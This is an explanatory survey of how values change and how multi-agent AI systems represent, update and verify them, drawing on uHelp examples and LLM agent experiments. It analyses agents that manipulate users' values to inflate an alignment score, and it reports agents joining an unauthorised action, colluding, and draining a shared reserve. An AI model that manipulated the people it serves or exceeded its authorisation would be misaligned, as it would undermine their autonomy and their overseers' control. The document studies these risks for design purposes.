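Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a list of five ways that values change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. Osman and d'Inverno say a value taxonomy can represent all five, and the last column of the table shows how.

| What changes | Example | Change to the taxonomy |
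|---|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | Add a label node or a whole new taxonomy |
| A value becomes relevant | Noise from wind turbines made health relevant to their design | Raise its importance from zero |
| Priorities shift | Car designers gave more weight to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists | Change the importances |
| The meaning shifts | Privacy came to mean control over data more than a room of one's own | Add or favour another branch |
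| The specification shifts | The EU outlawed battery cages, so animal welfare required different housing | Add or replace a property node |

The uHelp taxonomy illustrates the last two. Adding p₁ (offers of help) to p₂ (help actually given) changed how give and take was specified, and the older people's volunteers gave fairness a different meaning.

The boundaries depend on how abstractly one describes a value. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the car example could also count as a new specification of safety. The distinction matters when someone has to approve a change, because an engineer can reasonably replace one formula with another but shouldn't decide alone what fairness means.

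*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) returns to an older list by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which also includes abandoning a value, redistributing it within a society, and changing the standard for achieving it. Changing the standard would alter the tolerance in p₃, the condition for an even workload. If the volunteers lower it from 0.3 to 0.2, the month in which they did 6, 3, 3 and 0 tasks (an earth mover's distance of 0.25) goes from fair to unfair, although fairness has the same meaning and importance as before.

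### How fast values move

Schwartz holds that values transcend specific situations. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that Schwartz's theory allows no new values, only shifts in the importance of existing ones, and that these shifts have to follow the pattern of his circle of values. For example, a society that comes to care more about security should come to care less about stimulation.

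Osman and d'Inverno think that taxonomies of values do evolve, though rarely. Part of their disagreement with Schwartz is about how broadly to describe a value. His category of universalism includes protecting nature, so he can treat sustainability as an old value that people now apply to power stations. His model could also be used to check software that infers people's values. Power and universalism conflict in the model, so if a program infers that someone came to value both much more in the same month, it may well have made a mistake.

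Researchers who study values through surveys disagree about how fast values change. According to van de Poel's review, Geert Hofstede estimated that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens, while later studies found that the same values changed faster. Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and mostly keep them, so a society changes as younger generations replace older ones. He expected the effects of recessions and similar events to cancel out in the long run. Other studies have found that adults' values changed after migration, education, terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

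Generational replacement changes a population's values slowly. Suppose 40 per cent of today's adults put freedom first, 60 per cent of every new generation will, and nobody ever changes their mind. If the adult population takes 60 years to turn over, the share rises by a third of a percentage point a year, which a system with a five-year life could ignore.

A small community can change much faster because people join and leave. Suppose 100 uHelp members give speed an average weight of 0.3. If 30 members who also average 0.3 leave and 30 newcomers who average 0.7 replace them, the community's average rises to 0.42, although no one has changed the weight they give speed. Anyone monitoring the community should therefore follow the same members over time as well as the average, or they may mistake turnover for a change in members' values.

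### A taxonomy for each context

Osman and d'Inverno handle change with context-based taxonomies. A context-based taxonomy V_c = (N, E, I_c) has the same nodes and edges as the general taxonomy, but its own importances for the context c. A designer makes one as follows:

1. If the context needs a value or condition that the graph lacks, add it to the general taxonomy first.
2. Set the importance of every property node for this context, with 0 for those that are irrelevant.
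3. Calculate the importances of the nodes above them.
4. If the graph is hard to read, hide the branches that lead only to zeros.

The general graph therefore keeps growing and nothing in it disappears, so a community that drops a condition can restore it later by giving it a positive importance. Importances can differ between contexts, and between a context and the general taxonomy. For example, reciprocity can matter a great deal to uHelp as a whole but not at all to one community.

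In the uHelp example, the older people's volunteers give importance only to p₃, at 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno then imagine that the single parents see the larger graph and like the new idea, and that they change their own importances to 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃.

These revisions change the alignment score even if everyone behaves as before. The table uses the earlier satisfactions of 0.5 for give and take (p₁) and 0.9 for the division of work (p₃). Its first row assumes the parents originally gave p₁ the same 0.8.

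| Importances | Zero nodes removed | All three nodes counted | Divided by the sum of importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents before (p₁ 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.5 |
| Parents after (p₁ 0.8, p₃ 0.7) | 0.515 | 0.343 | 0.687 |
| Volunteers (p₃ 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

The behaviour appears better aligned with the volunteers' values than with the parents' revised values if the designer removes the zero nodes, which is optional. Otherwise, it appears better aligned with the parents' revised values.

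A change of values can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose that after the parents' revision the work becomes less evenly divided, and the satisfaction of p₃ falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Their score is now (0.4 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.445. This looks like an improvement on the earlier 0.4, although the only change in the community's behaviour was for the worse. A designer can avoid this mistake by scoring both periods under both sets of importances. The score stays at 0.4 under the old importances and falls from 0.515 to 0.445 under the new ones.

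This model records changes well but doesn't detect them. Osman and d'Inverno leave to later work the function that supplies the new importances. They define a context as a set of conditions that a program can check, but don't explore the implications. For example, a group of single parents who also look after their own elderly parents could meet the conditions for both uHelp contexts, which would make it unclear which importances apply.

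Osman and d'Inverno call the values of firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia "categorically different", which makes them a harder case than the two uHelp communities. New importances would be enough if the two groups only ranked the same values differently, but the general taxonomy has to grow if they hold different values. The paper doesn't list either group's values, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from ranking. Osman and d'Inverno also say that the institutions supplied the relevant values in advance in their work with firefighters, so the contrast may be partly between two official lists.

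### Telling a change of values from a passing mood

Suppose Marta, who coordinates volunteers, usually sends the nearest volunteer in 6 of her 10 cases each month, but in June does so in only 4. She may have started to care more about an even workload. But if her habits haven't changed and her choices are independent of each other, she will still send the nearest volunteer 4 times or fewer in about one month out of six. A program that updated its estimate after every such month would make about eight unnecessary updates a month for every 50 coordinators whose habits hadn't changed. A fall from 60 to 40 in 100 choices would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but at ten choices a month, it would take ten months to observe 100.

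More data can't show why Marta's choices changed. Perhaps the volunteer who lives nearest was ill in June. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences also vary with hunger, arousal and scarcity, and with how they are asked about them. For example, people prefer a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive rather than how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. People also plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it is within reach. A program that asks people in advance one month and observes their choices the next might therefore record a change of values in someone whose values haven't changed.

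Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. A single choice may reflect any of them. Tzeng and Dignum suggest that systems take account of compensating behaviour, which could help distinguish a lapse from a real change in values. If the cyclist in their example drives for three months without compensating, a program has good reason to ask him whether his values have changed.

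The program should ask more than once, some weeks apart and in different words. This is slower than updating automatically, and the questions may change what people value. Kanwal and Tran argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so someone who has to choose between speed and fairness every week may develop a firm opinion she didn't have before.

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend tracking a whole society's values with large surveys and ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in texts about a technology even when the texts don't name them. These methods could have shown the growing concern about the health effects of wind turbines, but they are too coarse for a community of 80 people, and texts overrepresent the values of people who write.

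Behaviour can stay the same after people's values have changed. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, where people privately reject a norm but follow it because they believe everyone else supports it. For example, every parent in uHelp might think the limit on requests is too strict but obey it for the sake of the others. A program that learned only from their behaviour would report strong support for the limit. An anonymous poll would reveal the problem, and publishing the result might quickly end the norm.

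### Who may authorise an update

Once a change seems real, someone must decide whether the system should follow it. Osman and d'Inverno give three examples of who might set a group's values: the company that makes an assistive robot, an elected board in a hospital, or all the members of a uHelp community by vote. They argue that norms should govern this process but leave those norms to future research.

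Who has the authority to make a change could reasonably depend on the kind of change. Software could adjust a member's own weights within a narrow range and tell her about it. Engineers could correct a formula if the new version gives the right answers on cases that members have already judged. Adopting a new meaning or dropping a condition should need the members' consent, because either can change who gets help.

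A majority vote may not be enough for that last kind. If the parents outnumbered the volunteers in a merged community, they could vote to bring back the limit on requests for everyone, and the 85-year-old man would lose his help even though the vote followed the rules. The community could require a larger majority for changes that take something away from a minority, although this would also make outdated rules harder to change.

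Van de Poel also separates whether values have changed from whether the change is good. A community might gradually become hostile to newcomers, and a system that follows every real change would adopt that hostility as readily as a growing concern for fairness. But a system that follows only improvements needs someone to decide what counts as one, and people have often seen decline in changes that later generations welcomed.

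### Agents that update at different times

Even a unanimously approved update can cause problems if it doesn't reach all the agents at once. Suppose a community with 12 volunteers exempts members who can't volunteer from the limit on requests. These members make 24 requests in the first month. Only four volunteers have assistants with the new rule, and the other eight assistants still reject the requests as violations. The four volunteers therefore do six of these tasks each, instead of two each under an even division. Every assistant is following values that the community approved at some point, but the group violates its condition for an even workload.

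A program that learns values from behaviour could make this worse. It might conclude that eight volunteers don't want to help older people, even though the volunteers never saw the requests. Agents also keep models of one another's values, which go out of date in the same way. In a community of 50 where every agent models every other, 49 models need correcting when one member's values change.

One remedy is to number each version of the taxonomy and set a date on which all agents switch. The switch then has to wait until the slowest agent is ready, and an agent from another maker may not switch at all. Alternatively, agents could accept requests that are valid under either version during a transition period. This works when the new rule permits more than the old one, but not when the new rule forbids, for good reason, something the old one permitted. A designer will also have to search again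 for suitable norms, and any proof about the old values does not cover the new ones.

### When agents change the people they serve

Agents that advise and remind people may influence what those people care about. If an agent's reward is the alignment score, it could use this influence to raise the score without behaving any better.

In the single parents' community, for example, behaviour scores 0.515 under the parents' revised importances, and perfect behaviour would score (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. But if the parents stopped caring about give and take and adopted the volunteers' importances, the score would rise to 0.81 even though nobody's behaviour had changed. An agent could therefore raise the score more by changing the parents' values than by serving them perfectly. Dividing by the sum of the importances would give perfect behaviour the highest score, 1. But changing the parents' values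 would still raise the score from 0.687 to 0.9, and might be much easier than achieving perfect behaviour.

The agent can manipulate people without intending to. Suppose that in some weeks it shows members a chart of workloads, and in other weeks a chart of requests and offers. If members talk more about an even workload after seeing the workload chart, and the agent learns how much each value matters to them from what they say, trial and error will lead it to show that chart more often.

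Kanwal and Tran cite several experiments as evidence that digital systems influence people. In one, with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In another, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. These are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but the experiments measured emotions, opinions and habits, and don't show whether such effects last long enough to change people's values.

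#### Which preferences count?

Kanwal and Tran build on work by Carroll and colleagues (2024), who extend the Markov decision process to preferences that change. In the resulting dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function is part of the state. An action can therefore change the world, the person's preferences, or both. This makes "do what she wants" ambiguous, because what she wants may depend on what the agent does.

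Suppose a woman has never volunteered, and an assistant could encourage her to start. Each number measures how good an option is for her compared with doing nothing.

| Option | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mention volunteering once | 1 | 2 |
| Urge her for months | −3 | 8 |

The assistant should mention volunteering once if it follows her present preferences, but spend months urging her to volunteer if it follows her later ones. Kanwal and Tran summarise the analysis as showing that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations, while training on people's ratings favours the preferences they have after the interaction.

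Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious criterion, under which an option is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every one of the person's possible reward functions. This rules out months of urging. But doing nothing always meets the criterion, and Kanwal and Tran expect it would often be the recommendation. The assistant couldn't even mention volunteering if the woman could develop in 20 different ways and would resent the suggestion in one of them. Doing nothing also has drawbacks in a group, since the same few volunteers would go on doing all the work.

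#### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran regard some influence as unavoidable and want to set limits on it. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of the interaction, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: the person doesn't look back at the end and regret what happened.
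- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences don't increase.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Reflective endorsement is a weak test on its own, because the agent may have produced the preferences the person later uses to judge the change. The woman in the example would warmly endorse the months of urging. Coherence has a similar weakness, since an agent can end the conflict between someone's diet and her love of cake by talking her out of the diet. Epistemic integrity rules out lies, but it would not stop the assistant from repeatedly showing the workload chart, which involves no lying.

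Bounded influence therefore has to do most of the work. In the published version, the size of the influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average of θₜ with the agent, average of θₜ under the baseline),

where θₜ is the person's preferences at that time and d is a measure of distance. Both Δ(t) at each step and its sum over all steps have to stay below a limit. But comparing averages can miss polarisation. Suppose a weight would have stayed at 0.5 without the agent, and the agent is equally likely to push it to 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Averaging the distances instead of comparing the averages would give 0.4.

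The limit also applies to each system separately, so ten assistants that may each shift a member's weight by 0.02 can together shift it by 0.2 if they all push in the same direction. A group of agents would need a shared limit and a way to divide it. Kanwal and Tran recognise that influence is harder to control when many people interact, but formalise only the case of one person.

They also acknowledge that they haven't settled on the distance measures, the limits or the baseline, and they report no experiments. Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted without the agent. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading for harm, as in addiction, because help would count as undue influence under the constraint.

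Part of the problem goes away if the importances used for scoring are fixed before the agent acts. If the parents' importances of 0.8 and 0.7 apply for three months whatever happens, an agent that looks only three months ahead gains nothing by changing them. An agent that plans further ahead still has something to gain. And if the parents really change their minds in the first week, the scoring won't reflect that until the three months are over.

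Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend value-robust designs, which remain good enough even if people come to rank or interpret their values differently. Suppose one rule scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 under three sets of values that a community might come to hold. Under this rule, an agent could gain at most 0.1 by moving people from one set to another. Under a rule that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, it could gain up to 0.85. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average, but that would be the second rule (0.67 against 0.63), which is far from good enough under the third set. Choosing the rule with the highest minimum would fit their aim better. Either way, the designers have to think of the possible sets of values in advance. If they had asked only the single parents, they would probably have missed the set that mattered to the 85-year-old man.

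## Groups of language-model agents

In the examples so far, an agent's values are numbers that somebody wrote down or a program learned. An agent built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, has no such list of values that anyone can look up. Its developers train it on vast amounts of writing and then on examples of better and worse answers, and whoever deploys it adds instructions in a prompt. Its values are the tendencies that result from this training and these instructions.

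These agents also deal with one another in ordinary language, so they can discuss anything people can put into words, including exceptions no designer foresaw. But any message may also change the behavior of the agent that reads it. Because software is easy to copy, a whole group may consist of copies of one model, all with the same quirks.

### Measuring values that nobody wrote down

Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, looked for Claude's values in its conversations with users. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, such as which career to choose. They worked in four steps:

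1. They drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. About 91 per cent were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model removed the conversations that turned mainly on facts, which left 308,210.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values in each response. For example, if a user complained that her role at work didn't suit her and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".
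4. A program sorted the labels into a hierarchy, and people edited the names of the groups.

Huang and colleagues found 3,307 distinct AI values in five broad groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent and "transparency" in 17.4 per cent. Most other values were rare, and many were associated with a particular task, such as "healthy boundaries" with relationship advice. Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. In a fifth of the supportive conversations, it expressed the same value as the user. They leave open whether this mirroring is proper responsiveness or flattery.

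The hierarchy has only label nodes, although it resembles a value taxonomy. "Transparency", for example, has no condition that a program could check, and it has a frequency instead of an importance. Frequency and importance can differ greatly, since a nurse may mention punctuality every day and saving a life once a year.

Human reviewers found that the labels described the conversations accurately 98.8 per cent of the time. But a label can accurately describe a response without identifying what produced it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations can't fully reveal underlying values. Claude also judged Claude's responses, and may be inclined to find helpfulness in them because its training stresses it. The counts also depend on how the prompt is worded. When prompted to list users' values, Claude found some in 45.1 per cent of conversations, but when prompted to classify its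 reaction to those values, it found values to react to in 64.3 per cent. Each conversation had one person and one model, so the data can't show how Claude treats other agents.

### Giving an agent a value profile

A designer can also try to set an agent's values in advance. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave language-model agents an explicit but very simple model of values. They used the answers of about 1,200 participants in the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, to place each participant on two three-level scales, one from traditional to secular-rational and the other from survival to self-expression. A language model then played each participant, with instructions that gave these positions, a short biography and a communication style. Pairs of agents from different cultures discussed topics such as the retirement age, usually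 for about 15 turns, and each agent kept a summary of its earlier conversations.

In about 4,000 conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values from the start. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted substantially later on, but low drift is of little use if most agents start with the wrong values. Agents with a persuasive style were less faithful to their profiles. Leaving out the demographic details helped with some models, perhaps because models given a person's age, country and religion rely partly on learned associations between those details and values.

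This suggests that an agent may not follow a value taxonomy just because it is in the prompt. A more cautious design would keep the taxonomy outside the model. In uHelp, a language model could talk to the members while an ordinary program counts tasks and refuses any assignment that breaks the condition for an even workload. The program would prevent the model from assigning half the work to one person, though the model could still influence who volunteers by how it words a request.

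### Five agents for five values

If a single model is bad at holding a mixture of values, a designer might give each value its own agent. In *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) trained five agents from the same open 12-billion-parameter model, one each for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They used data from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 113,800 questions and answers with people's revisions and moral labels. They trained the agents with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that the preferred answer in each pair of answers becomes more likely than the other.

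The system then combines the agents' answers to a question:

1. GPT-4.1 nano splits each answer into short moral claims. One answer from the care agent, for instance, yielded "Ensuring your child grows up healthy is important" and two others.
2. A classifier gives every claim a score for each of the five values.
3. A program combines the scores for every set of two or more values, which makes 26 sets. It averages either the scores or the rankings they produce, with or without extra weight for values whose scores are distributed unusually.
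4. For each way of averaging, the program compares the 26 winning claims with the answer that a person revised, and keeps the closest.
5. A language model turns that claim into a full answer.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent (loyalty) | 0.138 | 0.866 |
| All five answers merged directly | 0.132 | 0.865 |
| CVA-GS-DYN, an earlier way of merging answers | 0.145 | 0.875 |
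| New system, averaging scores | 0.159 | 0.883 |
| New system, averaging rankings with extra weights | 0.169 | 0.885 |

The best version beat the earlier method by 17 per cent on ROUGE-L and 1 per cent on BERTScore. Averaging rankings worked better than averaging scores, but the extra weights made almost no difference (0.1692 against 0.1691 on ROUGE-L).

ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure an answer's similarity to a reference text, here the answer that a person revised, rather than its alignment. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "You should tell your sister the truth", the answer "You should not tell your sister the truth" scores 0.93 and "Be honest with her" scores 0. BERTScore compares words by meaning, so it would give the second answer more credit, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is fair or caring either.

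A bigger problem is that in step 4 the system uses the reference answer to choose its own from 26 candidates, which should raise its scores. In real use there is no reference answer, so the scores don't show how well the system would choose without one. Length may have helped too, because the reference answers are short and the new system builds its answer on a single claim. Relying on a single claim also limits how far the system represents several values. When care and authority conflict, it picks one claim and drops the rest, whereas the methods for aggregating value systems try to work out a compromise.

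### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Even when all the agents are copies of one model, the group can develop a preference that none of them has alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five interactions and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

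Every group settled on one letter. Groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and those using the older Llama 2 took somewhat longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, consistent with chance. The bias appeared only after some experience. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. By the third interaction, M was ahead by 56 to 44, and further play widened the lead because agents nearly always repeat a letter that has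 just produced a match.

A convention can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the group. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents.

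This shows that 10,000 tests of an agent on its own can miss a bias that appears within three interactions. The result may not extend to values, because letters have no moral content.

### Moral judgements in pairs and threes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked language-model agents to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model rated the same dilemmas both alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

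All six models found the violations more acceptable in a group. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by a factor of about 5.2 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3, 2.2 for Llama 3.3, 2.0 for QwQ and Qwen2.5, and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. The increase for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. For the six models together, the increase was significant in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, but not in impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

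Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. One recent study found that people in groups give more weight to consequences. Depending on the model, groups of models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. Designers therefore can't assume that what restrains a human committee will also work on a committee of models.

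Part of the effect may come from the extra reasoning rather than from discussion with other agents. The study compares independent ratings with ratings made after six rounds of argument, and a single agent that went over the same dilemma six times might also change its rating.

### Holding a position under discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) includes a control for this in an experiment with newer models. The researchers gave ten agents positions on subsidies for electric cars and let them discuss the issue for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six survey questions, which the researchers converted into an opinion between −1 (against) and +1 (for). In the control, the agents answered the same questions without any discussion.

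The table shows the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) after the discussion. If half the agents were at −0.5 and half at +0.5, the spread would be 0.5.

| Model | Mixed opinions (spread 0.47 at the start) | Two firmly opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

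The Claude Opus 5 agents converge in both columns, but for different reasons. With mixed opinions, the spread falls to 0.14 even without discussion, so repeated questioning is enough to bring the agents together. With opposed camps and no discussion, the spread is 0.41 and every agent stays on its original side, as with the other four models. After discussion, only 60 per cent are still on that side. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also move towards the other camp, with their average movement rising from 0.16 to 0.33.

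Whether this is a fault depends on the agents' task. Agents meant to find the best policy should respond to good arguments. But suppose an assistant represents the 85-year-old man in a debate about the limit on requests for help. If it adopts the parents' view after 20 rounds, he no longer has a representative, and nobody has asked him whether he found the arguments convincing.

The models ranked in much the same order when the agents discussed a four-day working week. But each condition had only three to five runs, and because every group consisted of a single model, the results don't show how GPT-4.1 would fare in a debate with Opus.

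Some values also yield to pressure more easily than others. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this for 56 values from an earlier survey by Schwartz. For each value, an agent saw the answers of five others, some of which the researchers had pushed towards one extreme, and then answered ten yes-or-no questions itself. Another language model scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The susceptibility β is the slope of the line

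agent's score = β · (average score of the others) + constant.

If β is 0.5 and the others' average rises by 2 points, the agent's own score rises by 1. Over the 56 values, β averaged 0.61 for Gemma 3, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3. With Qwen3-8B, agents held on to true friendship and self-discipline but were easily swayed on preserving their public image. They also moved further when the others supported the same value in varied ways than when the others all gave similar answers.

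Susceptibility matters more when agents pass their work along a chain. If each layer of agents passed on exactly the share β of a shift, three layers would leave 94 per cent of it for a value with a β of 0.98, 21 per cent for 0.59, and 2 per cent for 0.28. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for three values with these susceptibilities in five-agent layers of Qwen3-8B. The shift persisted for the value with a β of 0.98 and faded quickly for the one with 0.28. A designer could use such figures to decide which values to monitor and where in a chain to put the least susceptible model.

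### Draining a shared reserve

Agents can also harm one another without communicating. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each manage an electricity user with a surplus by day and a demand at night. They can store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw on it, or reduce their own use. They are told to keep their own supply going, and they can't communicate.

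The reserve refills by a logistic rule. If it holds S units out of a possible K, it gains r · S · (1 − S/K) each round, and the gain is greatest when the reserve is half full. With K = 100 and r = 0.4, for example, it gains 10 units at a level of 50 but only 6.4 at a level of 20. A group that keeps drawing 12 units a round therefore ends up with a smaller reserve that also refills more slowly. To sustain the reserve, the group would have to cut its draw by at least a sixth.

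The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the maximum refill rate, and all three overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher. At 20 per cent, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, so they saved almost nothing. The reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents later had less energy for themselves.

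Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, although it does explain mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users would keep the reserve going if each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, so that a benefit ten rounds away still counted for 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The models acted as if future rounds counted for much less than that, although their own supply depended on the reserve.

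The ban on communication probably worsened the outcome. Also, two of the three models are small versions built for speed and low cost. The obvious next test is to let the agents talk, or to give them a norm such as a cap on withdrawals and see whether they follow it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide group failures into three types:

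- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. This happened to the volunteers' assistants when only four of the twelve had received the new rule about requests.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance when sellers' programs keep prices high together.

The remedy depends on the type of failure. Better communication may be enough for agents that want the same thing, while agents with different goals also need incentives or commitments they can trust. The type isn't always obvious. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome of the energy experiment a coordination failure, but each agent was looking after its own supply, which makes it a conflict by Hammond's definition.

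Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, lack of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak security. Emergent agency means that a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Outside these simulations, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents being tested had joined an unauthorised action.

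Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its own user would not prevent conflict, because the users' interests may diverge. They recommend testing agents together as well as in isolation. This is sound advice, but following it would take many tests because the results depend so heavily on the model. If the members of a uHelp community could choose among five models for their assistants, a group of ten could have 1,001 different combinations of models, and each model update would require new tests.

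## What can be proved about a group's behaviour

Testing covers only the situations someone thought to try. Russell demands more than this, namely systems that are "provably aligned", but researchers use "guarantee" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about every behaviour of a model | No sequence of events in the model gives a uHelp volunteer more than five tasks a week | The model leaves out nothing that matters |
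| A proof about the optimal policy | An agent that maximises its reward always takes the safe route | The reward is right, and the agent learns to maximise it |
| A statistical bound from tests | Fewer than 1 in 100 runs end badly, with 95 per cent confidence | The test runs are independent and resemble real use |
| Monitoring during operation | A program blocks any assignment that would give a volunteer a sixth task | The program sees every assignment and can act in time |

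All four also assume that the property captures what people want.

The statistical bound is the easiest to calculate. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300 this is about 5 per cent, so 300 clean runs justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. For a group, a run means a run of the whole group, so a thousand exchanges among the same 24 agents count as one run, because each agent's choices depend on what the others did before.

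### Checking every run

A model checker is a program that takes a system with a finite number of states and examines every possible sequence of steps from the start, rather than a sample. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or produces one that breaks it.

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have applied this method to agents' ethical rules for over a decade. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. Two simulated people start at the edge, and each has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. A robot is heading for a goal but can protect someone instead. Before each move, a component called a consequence engine simulates every action available to the robot. It keeps the actions that are best for the people and, among those, the ones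 best for the robot.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person in danger. But the team did prove a weaker property for each person:

always (if the person is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, they never fall into the hole).

They hadn't expected this to hold for both people, since the robot can't rescue two at once. It holds because, in this set-up, the robot's first move always takes it to a far corner. Whenever both people are then in danger, the hole lies between the robot and the second person, so there is no safe path to that person and the property requires nothing. PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, showed that the first person never falls but the second falls in about 72 per cent of runs, even though the robot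 satisfies the property in every run.

The model is also much simpler than a real robot. In an earlier experiment with small physical robots, a similar engine saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and the model's mainly to the model's crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step.

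They also checked the engine without the grid, by giving it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. The engine never chose an action that puts a person in the hole unless every other action would too.

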